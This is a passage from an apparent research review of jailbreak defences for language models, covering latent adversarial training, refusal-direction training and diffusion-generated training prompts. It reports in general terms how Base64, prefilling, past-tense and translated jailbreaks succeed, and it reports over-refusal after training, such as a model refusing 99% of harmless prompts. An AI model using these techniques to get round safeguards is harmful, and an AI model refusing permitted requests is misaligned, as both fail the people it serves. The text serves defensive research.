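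A simple version could use the pairs of Ball and colleagues. Let $\delta = h(s_j) - h(s)$ be the change that a jailbreak makes to the activation of a request, and let $P$ project onto the directions in which activations of ordinary text vary appreciably. The share of the change that lies outside those directions is

$$\frac{\lVert \delta - P\delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

As with adversarial images, this share means little without a baseline. Adding the same role play or suffix to a harmless request also changes its activation, and some of that change will fall outside the main directions. If jailbreaks push activations off the manifold, the share should be larger for successful jailbreaks than for failed ones and for harmless requests with the same additions, whereas if they push activations along it, the share should be about the same for all three. Because the natural-text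 region is probably curved and may have gaps, researchers would also have to check the distance to the nearest activations of ordinary text and repeat the measurement at several layers.

They could then test which part of the change causes the model to comply by adding $P\delta$ and the remainder separately to the activation of the plain request. If $P\delta$ alone produces a harmful answer, the jailbreak doesn't need to leave the main directions of ordinary text. If only the remainder does, that strongly supports the first picture. None of the six studies makes this comparison, though together they have much of the material. Ball and colleagues have jailbroken and plain versions of the same requests, and Zhang and colleagues have jailbreak prompts with harmless content.

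## Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is meant to protect a model whether jailbreaks push its activations off the data manifold or along it. While the model processes a harmful request, a training algorithm changes its activations in the way that most favours a harmful answer, then updates the weights so that the model refuses anyway. If the model refuses for all activations near those of a plain harmful request, it should also refuse any jailbreak whose activations are among them.

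### How the method works

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed the version that later jailbreak studies usually take as their baseline. They start with harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Write $f(x)$ for the activations that a request $x$ produces at a chosen layer, and $g$ for the rest of the model. The algorithm first looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer $r$ likely and the refusal $c$ unlikely, by minimising

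$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P\big(r \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(c \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\Big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the perturbed activations within a ball around the original ones. The algorithm searches for $\delta$ by projected gradient descent. At each step, it calculates how the loss changes with $\delta$ and moves $\delta$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If $\delta$ is then longer than $\epsilon$, the algorithm shrinks it back to length $\epsilon$.

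The algorithm then holds $\delta$ fixed, exchanges the two answers and updates the model's weights to reduce

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P\big(c \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(r \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

A model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything, so Sheshadri and colleagues add a loss on harmless requests, which they leave unperturbed. This loss either rewards helpful answers or penalises predictions that differ from the original model's. The perturbations are applied only during training, so users get an ordinary model with new weights.

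Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the activations at the request's tokens. They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four spread through the model. For jailbreaks they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit on the perturbation's size. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) later implemented the method in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They perturbed the embeddings as well as these four layers, set the limit to 6, and alternated 16 search steps with 4 weight updates.

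The activations at layer 30 may end up much farther than 6 from their original values, even though the perturbation at each layer is limited to 6. The perturbation at layer 8 changes everything the model computes afterwards, and the algorithm adds new perturbations on top. The total change at layer 30 depends on how strongly the layers in between amplify the earlier changes.

### From unforeseen failures to jailbreaks

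In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) applied latent adversarial training (LAT), which researchers had already used on image classifiers, to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to fix failures that developers had not found. A developer can't search all possible inputs, but a model's inner layers represent concepts more compactly, so a small change there may cause a failure that otherwise only a rare prompt would trigger. They note that many activations correspond to no real input and regard this as the method's advantage, because it lets training reach failures that known attacks miss.

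Casper and colleagues used an untargeted version of latent adversarial training (LAT), in which the perturbation makes the correct output less likely without aiming at a particular wrong one. They first implanted trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a specific trigger sets off, and then trained the models on clean data. They compared LAT to training with perturbed inputs and to training with randomly perturbed activations. On ImageNet, LAT gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on normal images and robustness to 18 unfamiliar attacks. In Llama-2-7B, LAT removed trojans better than embedding perturbations on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of all three methods entrenched a trojan. They did not test jailbreaks.

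Sheshadri and colleagues used the targeted version of latent adversarial training, and the table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. AutoPrompt, like GCG, optimises individual tokens, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
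|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

For every attack except PAIR, most of the improvement came from ordinary refusal training. The last column also combines two kinds of perturbation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the deeper layers. On Llama-2-7B, where the researchers tested embedding perturbations separately, adding latent ones gave the best average robustness. The untargeted version did much worse than the targeted one against GCG and prefilling. The absolute figures depend heavily on the grader. With a different automatic grader, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3-8B was 54% instead of 8.9%, though the differences between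 methods were similar.

The strongest argument for LAT in these experiments is its computational efficiency. R2D2, an earlier method, trains on suffixes that GCG generates during training. On Llama-2-7B, LAT did as well as R2D2 or better on nearly every measure, with less than one seven-hundredth of the computation.

### Perturbing embeddings or a single direction

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) applies the perturbations to the token embeddings, before the first layer. Its loss has the same structure, with one term for the refusal, one against the harmful answer and one for harmless requests. The paper also introduces a variant that needs no harmless data because its loss discourages large departures from the model's original behaviour.

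"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" limits the perturbation of each token's embedding to a ball whose radius is set relative to the average length of an embedding. The radius was 5% of that length for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and up to 10% for smaller models. Finding one perturbation took 10 steps and about 1/128 of the compute needed to generate one of R2D2's suffixes. Training on these perturbations made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters substantially more robust to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, although the test used only 40 harmful requests.

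For most tokens, a ball around the embedding with a radius of 5% of the average embedding length probably contains no other token's embedding. If so, the training covered hardly any alternative prompts, yet it still protected the models against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation based on a much simpler model, in which the prompt is a list of worked examples and a suffix attack alters the last few. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues (2025) found that training on suffixes of one length protects against suffixes of up to roughly the square of that length. Both results suggest that robustness can extend well beyond the perturbations used in training.

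Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, do without the search. Their method, ReFAT, always applies the same kind of perturbation, which removes the refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues discovered. For each training batch, they recompute the refusal direction as a unit vector $\hat{r}$ and replace each activation $h$ of a harmful request with

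$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h + \bar{r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average component of harmless prompts along $\hat{r}$. The request then looks harmless along this one direction and stays the same in all others, and training teaches the model to refuse it anyway. The model has to learn to recognise harmful requests from other features. This made three models more resistant to a range of attacks.

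Yu and colleagues justify the method by showing that GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten jailbreaks all shift activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the activations' component along the refusal direction to its average for plain harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working. But this intervention, like the steering in Ball and colleagues' experiments, probably makes a model more likely to refuse any request. The experiment therefore shows that a strong refusal signal can override a jailbreak, but not that suppressing the signal is all a jailbreak does.

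In early tests, Yu and colleagues set the component along $\hat{r}$ to zero without adding $\bar{r}$, and the models' performance fell sharply. They suspect that this moved the activations outside their usual distribution, because activations on harmless prompts are not centred on zero in that direction.

### Where the perturbations go

LAT limits the length of a perturbation but not its direction. Suppose that activations have 4,096 dimensions and that, near a given request, ordinary text varies along only 40 of them. These 40 directions form the tangent space, the flat space that best fits the manifold at that point. A random vector of length 6 has an expected share of $40/4096$ of its squared length in the tangent space, so its component there has a length of about

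$$6\sqrt{\frac{40}{4096}} \approx 0.6$$

Almost all of a random perturbation would therefore point off the manifold. The figure of 40 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real dimension and a smooth manifold may not exist.

LAT doesn't use random perturbations, though. In a small ball, the best perturbation for the attack points along the gradient of the loss, so its direction depends on where the model is most sensitive. If the gradient is typically $s$ times as large along each tangent direction as along each of the others, the tangent space receives a share of

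$$\frac{40\,s^2}{40\,s^2 + 4056}$$

With $s = 1$, this share is 1%, the same as for a random vector. With $s = 10$, it is about half, and the on-manifold component has a length of 4.2. With $s = 0.1$, it is about 0.01%, and the component has a length of 0.06.

There are arguments for both a low and a high $s$. Stutz and colleagues expected an image classifier's loss to be almost flat along the manifold near a correctly classified image, which would make $s$ small. But a chat model has to respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, which are both ordinary text, so its tendency to refuse must change along some natural directions. Yu and colleagues report that removing the refusal signal, which comes from a difference between ordinary prompts, approximates the worst perturbation. This suggests that more than 1% of an optimised perturbation lies in natural directions, though the exact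 share can't be worked out from this result.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared random and gradient-based perturbations in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. They perturbed one layer at a time before every generated token. When they perturbed the most vulnerable layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model gave harmful answers to 41% of requests under random perturbations and 82% under gradient-based ones. In a smaller model, the loss also rose much more steeply along the gradient direction than along a random one.

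These perturbations are large, although Gu and colleagues describe them as small. They scale each random perturbation so that its entries have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation's entries, which gives it exactly the same length as the activation. A random vector of that length is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees and makes it about 1.4 times as long. Even at the weakest layer, activations survive this change 59% of the time, which is as notable as the failures.

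They then trained models to keep giving their original answers under such random perturbations, a method they call layer-wise adversarial patch training. It lowered the peak success rate from 60% to 28% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 36% to 13% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These figures are mainly evidence that the method helps against the kind of random perturbation used in training.

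An experiment on classifiers gives better evidence that the direction matters in training. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) made two changes to reduce the computation LAT needs. They froze the model and trained only a small correction to its activations, restricted to a few directions. They also searched for perturbations in a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, then applied them to the full model. Together, these changes reduced the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, but the resulting models were somewhat less robust than with standard LAT. On a film-review task with Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% after standard LAT and 97% without a defence.

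The defence's success depended on which neurons the copy kept. In a smaller model, GCG succeeded 97% of the time without any defence, 95% when the researchers removed neurons from the copy at random, and 33% when the copy kept the neurons with the most influence on the loss. The perturbations from both copies had the same maximum length, but those from the randomly reduced copy apparently pointed in directions that didn't matter to the full model.

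Researchers could test whether LAT's perturbations follow the data manifold or leave it by saving them during training and measuring what share of each lies in the directions in which activations of ordinary text vary. They would need to compare that share with the shares for random perturbations of the same length and for the shifts that real jailbreaks cause. They should also repeat the measurement as training proceeds, because once a model resists movement along the refusal direction, the search has to find another weakness, which may lie in directions where ordinary activations vary less. They could then train one model only on the part of each perturbation that lies in the ordinary directions and another only on the rest, with both parts scaled to the same length, and test both models against text jailbreaks.

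### Whether the ball covers what a prompt can reach

The case for LAT can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. A jailbroken version of a harmful request shifts the activations by no more than the permitted perturbation.
2. After training, the model refuses under every permitted perturbation.
3. This holds for new harmful requests as well as for those in the training data.

If all three are true, the model refuses every jailbreak. Let $J(x)$ be the set of shifts that jailbreaks of the request $x$ can cause and $\mathcal{S}$ the permitted set. If $J(x)$ lies inside $\mathcal{S}$, then

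$$\max_{\delta \in J(x)} L_{\text{defence}} \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L_{\text{defence}}$$

so reducing the worst loss in the ball also limits the worst loss that any prompt can cause.

The premise that a jailbreak's shift fits inside the ball is doubtful. A ball of radius 6 can contain the activations of other prompts, since the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found was much less than 6 apart, but a jailbreak and the plain request need not be that close. A fluent jailbreak may change the tone, setting, length and apparent purpose of a request at once. If it moves the activation by only 2 along each of 40 natural directions, the total distance is $2\sqrt{40} \approx 12.6$, more than twice the radius. Yu and colleagues and Ball and colleagues compared jailbreak shifts by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so their comparisons don't measure how large the shifts are.

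Jailbreaks also add tokens, often hundreds of them, and the model's later layers can read the activations at every one. LAT changes activations only at tokens already in the plain request. Zhu and Zhu showed that changing an existing activation can sometimes imitate an added token, but only for one attention head at one layer, and nothing guarantees that it can imitate several hundred tokens.

The premise that the model refuses throughout the ball is hard to check. Sixteen gradient steps find a harmful perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. Training may also fail to make the loss small for the perturbations it finds, as Mądry and colleagues saw with colour photographs. It could also reduce the loss by making the activations larger, so that a perturbation of fixed size has less effect, without making refusals more robust to rewording.

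If most of each perturbation points off the manifold, latent adversarial training would also waste capacity by mostly teaching the model to handle activations that no prompt produces. It would teach the model little about perturbations along the manifold. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues found that training image classifiers on pixel attacks hardly helped against on-manifold attacks.

Defenders of LAT can reply that training on a superset of the real threats is safe, because a model that refuses from every activation in the ball also refuses from the few that prompts can reach. Casper and colleagues make this point when they call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks, meaning a version of the same problem with fewer constraints. The inequality supports this argument only when the ball contains the jailbreak's shift. The ball can miss that shift if it is too small in the few directions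 a fluent jailbreak uses, even if it is too large in thousands of irrelevant ones.

Enlarging the ball is not a free solution. Suppose that a harmful request $x$ and a harmless request $x'$ have the same number of tokens and

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le \epsilon$$

One permitted perturbation then turns the activations of $x$ into those of $x'$. The rest of the model receives the same input in both cases but is trained to refuse in one and help in the other. It can do both only if the earlier layers move the activations of the two requests farther apart. Otherwise, the model will give harmful answers to some perturbed requests or refuse some harmless ones.

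### Refusals of harmless requests

Merzouk and colleagues measured refusals on 1,000 prompts that sound harmful but are harmless, such as questions about chemistry or computer security. Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them before LAT and 99% after.

Sheshadri and colleagues had reported almost no mistaken refusals. Their LAT version of Llama-3-8B complied with 99.8% of harmless requests GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. The two studies used different models, training runs and tests. Merzouk and colleagues took their prompts from a benchmark designed to provoke mistaken refusals, while those of Sheshadri and colleagues were easy enough that the original model answered all of them. A model can pass the easier test and still refuse nearly everything that sounds dangerous. Merzouk and colleagues also had a competing method to promote, so someone without a stake in the comparison should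 repeat it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared LAT with their own steering method on four models. LAT was safer on three of them. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but steering preserved the model's usefulness much better. LAT sets the trade-off between safety and usefulness during training, whereas a developer can adjust the strength of steering afterwards.

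The competing method of Merzouk and colleagues raises a more basic doubt about why LAT works, because it uses the same perturbations but no harmful requests. It trains the model to disagree with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", while the perturbations push it towards agreeing. After this training, Qwen3-8B refused 66% of the prompts that sound harmful, 13 percentage points more than the original model. In Mistral-7B, eight training steps reduced the success rate of six kinds of attack by 82% on average.

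A ball around the activations of "I insult people" is very unlikely to contain those of a jailbroken request for a weapon. Covering the reachable activations therefore can't be why this training works, and it may not be the main reason that LAT on harmful requests works either. Raising the limit on the ball's size beyond 1 also brought little further benefit, less than we would expect if coverage were the explanation.

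Control experiments by Merzouk and colleagues suggest that part of the protection is not specific to safety. The team also trained the model on reversed answers, which taught it to agree with the undesirable statements, and on randomly shuffled answers. Both versions eventually resisted plain harmful requests too, but lost much of their general ability. A low attack success rate can therefore come from a model that has become less capable or less willing to answer, so it is weak evidence of robustness unless researchers also test harmless requests.

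### Keeping perturbations near natural activations

None of these methods confines the perturbations to a learned manifold, though several keep them closer to natural activations than a limit on their size alone would. Casper and colleagues kept each number in a perturbed activation within the range of values in the current batch, to avoid what they call "an irrelevant part of the latent space". This restriction is loose, because each number can be within its normal range even if the combination never occurs. They also tried scaling the size limit to how much each neuron varies, and saw no clear difference.

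ReFAT perturbs activations along only one direction, setting their component along it to a value typical of harmless prompts. That value may be unnatural when combined with the content of a harmful request.

Sheshadri and colleagues came closest, in an appendix. They argue that a ball is unnatural because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They therefore applied the limit after whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the sample activations vary equally in every direction. With the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the sample, this amounts to

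$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta \le \epsilon^2$$

which is a limit on the Mahalanobis length of the perturbation. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, the perturbation can go 100 times as far along the first. The search can then make the large moves that a fluent rewording might cause while staying close to the sample in the directions where it hardly varies. It still treats the activations as a single ellipsoid, with no curves or gaps.

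They tested this only on unlearning, trying to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. The table shows how much knowledge of the books the models revealed, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the prompt contained a summary of the books.

| Limit on the perturbation | Unlearning without LAT | Unlearning with LAT | Change in MMLU accuracy from LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.116 | 0.039 | −1.7 points |
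| Ball after whitening | 0.130 | 0.119 | +0.8 points |

LAT with the ordinary ball removed two thirds of the remaining knowledge and slightly reduced general ability. With whitening, it removed less than a tenth and did no measurable harm. Perhaps LAT's benefit and its harm to general ability both come mainly from directions in which natural activations hardly vary. But the whitened experiment also restricted how the model's weights could change, which may explain part of the difference. Forgetting a series of novels is also a different task from refusing a jailbreak.

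## Jailbreaks written in ordinary language

Latent adversarial training searches a limited region of activations, so it may miss a jailbreak that rewords a request enough to move its activations outside that region. Some well-known jailbreaks do this in ordinary language, without optimisation. The simplest explanation is that safety training never included requests of that form and did not generalise to them.

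### Abilities that safety training did not reach

Wei and colleagues use the term mismatched generalisation for cases where pretraining gives a model abilities that safety training does not cover. They tested the idea by looking at models' answers rather than their activations. In their main example, they encoded 32 harmful requests in Base64 and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them and Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% for the plain requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered only 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. The attack therefore needed an ability that only the stronger models had, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

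However, the unfamiliar input was not enough by itself. When the researchers encoded the request but not the answer, the success rate fell to 9% (three of 32 requests) for GPT-4 and 0% for Claude.

Claude v1.3 also shows how narrow the effect of safety training can be. There is some evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and it refused every role-play jailbreak in the test, even when the request inside was harmless. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

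Some fluent jailbreaks exploit a different kind of failure. Wei and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase raised the success rate to 22%, compared with 6% for a neutral "Hello!" They attribute this to competing objectives, since a refusal is an unlikely continuation of an answer that has begun agreeably. More safety data wouldn't remove this conflict, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards.

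### Requests in the past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) is the simplest test of mismatched generalisation. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did the same thing in the past. They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if at least one produced a harmful answer. The table shows success rates as judged by GPT-4.

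| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The 20 attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense rewording already worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. When Llama-3 70B judged the responses under stricter instructions, the past-tense success rate for GPT-4o was 65%.

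R2D2 was trained against GCG suffixes, yet it was the easiest model to get past with a change of tense. It also answered 23% of direct requests, so its refusals were already weak, but training on gibberish had not taught it to refuse a fluent question.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%. The model had learned to refuse past-tense requests on topics that the new data did not contain, which is good evidence that its earlier refusal training had lacked requests in this form.

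The repair also raised the refusal rate on 100 borderline but harmless requests from 3% to 22%. With a smaller share of refusals in the training data, 2%, the attack success rate was 24% and mistaken refusals rose only to 6%. The experiment had no comparison model trained on the same number of present-tense refusals, so some of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to refuse anything.

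Attacks on OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, suggest that a model can notice that a request might be harmful and answer it anyway. In successful attacks, summaries of the reasoning show that the models often acknowledged the possible harm, then treated the request as a historical question. This fits the finding that models represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse.

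### Translation, and what still works

Translation was the other early example. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that in 2023, requests translated into languages with little training data bypassed GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for languages with plenty of data.

Refusal training carries over to other languages better than to other tenses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest this may be because models trained mostly on English map different languages to similar internal representations, whereas different tenses need distinct ones, but they did not measure activations to check. One study described in *Minionese* examined activations in 14 languages and found that the refusal direction transfers between them. It attributed the remaining jailbreaks to harmful and harmless requests being less clearly separated outside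 English.

Newer models have mostly closed the safety gap between English and other languages, though unevenly. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that translating a request no longer works well on its own. But in longer conversations, human translators got much higher success rates than machine translation in isiXhosa and isiZulu, so some apparent safety in those languages came from garbled prompts. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) compared the same adversarial prompts on 14 models in English and in Korean, which has far more training data than isiZulu. Korean lowered the average harm score by about 10 points out of 100. When they removed the jailbreak wording and asked directly, Korean lowered the score only slightly for closed models and raised it for open ones.

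Rewording requests in the past tense has kept working for longer. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with 60 requests in English and Hausa, each in several tenses. The models gave unsafe answers to 60% of present-tense requests, 84% of past-tense ones and 43% of future-tense ones. In English, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 38% in the present tense to 83% in the past tense. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2024, because the models already answered most of the present-tense requests. Many of those requests were about things like cheating in exams or tampering with electricity meters, which developers probably treat less strictly than weapons.

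Hausa had no consistent effect on safety. GPT-5.1 was less safe in Hausa than in English, Claude was somewhat safer, and Gemini was about the same. Said and Sani suspect that developers trained their models on the published attacks.

Scores in *aiXamine* (2026) fit that suspicion. Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 all scored above 96 out of 100 for resisting ciphers, a fixed and well-known type of attack. Against PAIR, which writes new fluent prompts for each target, they scored 96, 75 and 20 respectively. By August 2026, the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had found no jailbreak that worked reliably across a whole domain of misuse for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fluent jailbreaks are therefore avoidable, though these tests don't show how the stronger models resist them.

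### Two sources of error

Adding examples of each new attack to the training data always leaves the developer one step behind. Hu and colleagues try to train on the whole range of likely harmful prompts instead. Ideally, adversarial training would minimise the worst-case loss averaged over the true distribution $q$ of prompts and responses, which Hu and colleagues call the population robust risk $R_{\text{pop}}$. In practice, the average runs over a finite dataset, which gives the empirical robust risk $R_{\text{emp}}$, and the search finds only an approximate maximum. If $\hat{R}$ is the loss that training actually measures, then

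$$R_{\text{pop}} - \hat{R} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}} - \hat{R})}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

The approximation error is large when the dataset represents $q$ badly, for example because it has no past-tense requests. The optimisation error is large when the search misses the worst perturbations around the prompts in the dataset. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods, including latent adversarial training, worked on the optimisation error and neglected the approximation error. A better search around a present-tense request doesn't help if the past-tense version is far from it.

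They divide jailbreaks along the same lines. Let $\tilde{q}(x)$ be the probability of a prompt $x$ among all pairs in $q$ whose response is harmful, and let $\tilde{p}_\theta(x)$ be the corresponding probability according to a particular model. A prompt is data-specific if $\tilde{q}(x)$ is high, meaning that in human text such a prompt plausibly precedes a harmful response. A prompt is model-specific if

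$$\tilde{q}(x) < \tilde{p}_\theta(x)$$

with $\tilde{q}(x)$ low and $\tilde{p}_\theta(x)$ high. It leads to harm because of a quirk in one model. A historical question about explosives is a plausible data-specific prompt, and a GCG suffix is the standard model-specific one.

### Training on likely harmful prompts

Sampling data-specific prompts requires working backwards from a harmful response to prompts that might have preceded it. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it has no convenient way to fill in the text before a given response. A diffusion language model learns to restore missing tokens anywhere in a passage, so researchers can fix the response and have the model fill in the prompt.

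Distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses this to enlarge the training set. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours with LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They ran the candidates on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 for each behaviour that drew the most harmful answers. They trained the model to refuse these prompts while an algorithm perturbed the token embeddings, as in the continuous training of Xhonneux and colleagues. Another term in the loss kept the model's answers to ordinary conversations close to the original ones.

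DAT combines both views of jailbreaks, since its generated prompts are meant to cover ordinary language and its perturbed embeddings almost surely correspond to no text. Hu and colleagues effectively removed the limit on the size of the perturbations and restricted only the number of search steps, so the perturbed embeddings may be far from any real token.

They support the method with a theorem. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the diffusion model's distribution of prompts differs from the true one by a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$ on average, then

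$$\left| R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta) \right| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the risk on generated prompts. Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound is empty, since two quantities between $-M$ and $M$ can't differ by more than $2M$ anyway. Hu and colleagues don't measure $\varepsilon$, and for distributions over whole prompts it could be close to 1. The theorem also describes unfiltered samples, whereas DAT keeps fewer than 2% of them. It explains why a better generator should help but gives no practical guarantee.

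### Results on Llama-3-8B

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful requests. In the table, "likely prompts" come from a diffusion model, and "random typos" are up to 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled letters and capitals. The worst case is the share of requests for which at least one attack worked. MixAT, an earlier method, trains on both optimised text and embedding perturbations. The last column shows compliance with XSTest's harmless questions.

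| Training | Suffix (GCG) | PAIR | Random typos | Likely prompts | Worst case | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Continuous (embeddings) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Likely prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
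| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

LAT and continuous training stopped nearly all suffix attacks but gave almost no protection against likely prompts, so a developer who tested only with GCG would have thought these models safe. DAT was about as good against suffixes and far better against likely prompts, so its worst-case attack success rate was less than half that of MixAT, the next best method. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the worst-case rate was 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT and 93% for continuous training.

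A model trained on the generated prompts without embedding perturbations resisted likely prompts even better than DAT did, but random typos still broke it on 88% of requests. Continuous training had the opposite pattern. Xiao and colleagues found similar results with image classifiers trained against only one kind of attack.

Likely prompts succeeded 54% of the time against a model trained on one generated prompt per behaviour, and 22% of the time against a model trained on 16. The model in the main results also trained on 16 prompts per behaviour, but the success rate against it was 32%. The models in this comparison answered only about 40% of the XSTest questions, so they may simply have refused more.

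Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 best candidates per behaviour and another on the 16 worst, and compared them at equal compliance with harmless requests. The model trained on the best candidates resisted likely prompts for 78% of requests, compared with 39% for the other. Training on one good candidate per behaviour gave 46% resistance, which was still higher than training on 16 bad ones.

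### Whether the prompts are really natural

These results fit the view that the remaining jailbreaks are on-manifold and that earlier training missed them. But DAT improves most on an attack whose prompts come from the same kind of generator that produced its training data. Although the harmful requests were different, the model may have learned to recognise the style of diffusion-written prompts.

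PAIR gives a more independent check, since an ordinary language model writes its prompts. On Llama-3-8B, its success rate was 13% after continuous training and 8% after DAT, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 requests. The drop on Qwen2.5-14B, from 14% to 0%, is much more convincing, although MixAT reached 2% without any generated prompts. Hu and colleagues motivate their method with failures on past-tense and translated requests, but they include neither among their attacks, though these would be the obvious test.

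It is also unclear how natural a "likely" prompt is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt given a response is

$$q(x \mid y) = \frac{q(x)\, q(y \mid x)}{q(y)}$$

so a prompt can score well because people often write it or because it leads strongly to that response. Suppose one prompt has $q(x) = 10^{-20}$ and $q(y \mid x) = 10^{-30}$, and another has $10^{-28}$ and $10^{-20}$. The second is 100 times as likely given the response, even though people would write it 100 million times less often. A sampler that works perfectly could therefore return odd prompts.

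Hu and colleagues filtered candidates by their effect on the target model, so "likely" in the comparison of good and bad candidates means likely to make this model give a harmful answer. Training on effective attacks worked better than training on ineffective ones, but this doesn't show that the effective attacks lie closer to human text. Selecting for success on one model may even favour prompts specific to that model.

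Both the definitions and the measurements concern prompts. A fluent prompt probably produces activations in the same region as natural text, but Hu and colleagues did not record activations.

The drop in compliance from 66% to 46% matters to anyone who wants to use DAT, but it can't explain DAT's advantage over continuous training, which ended with the same compliance. Hu and colleagues also varied the strength of training and found that DAT was more robust at each level of compliance. When its compliance was close to the original model's, DAT was about as robust to likely prompts as earlier methods that lost much more compliance.

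### Transfer between models

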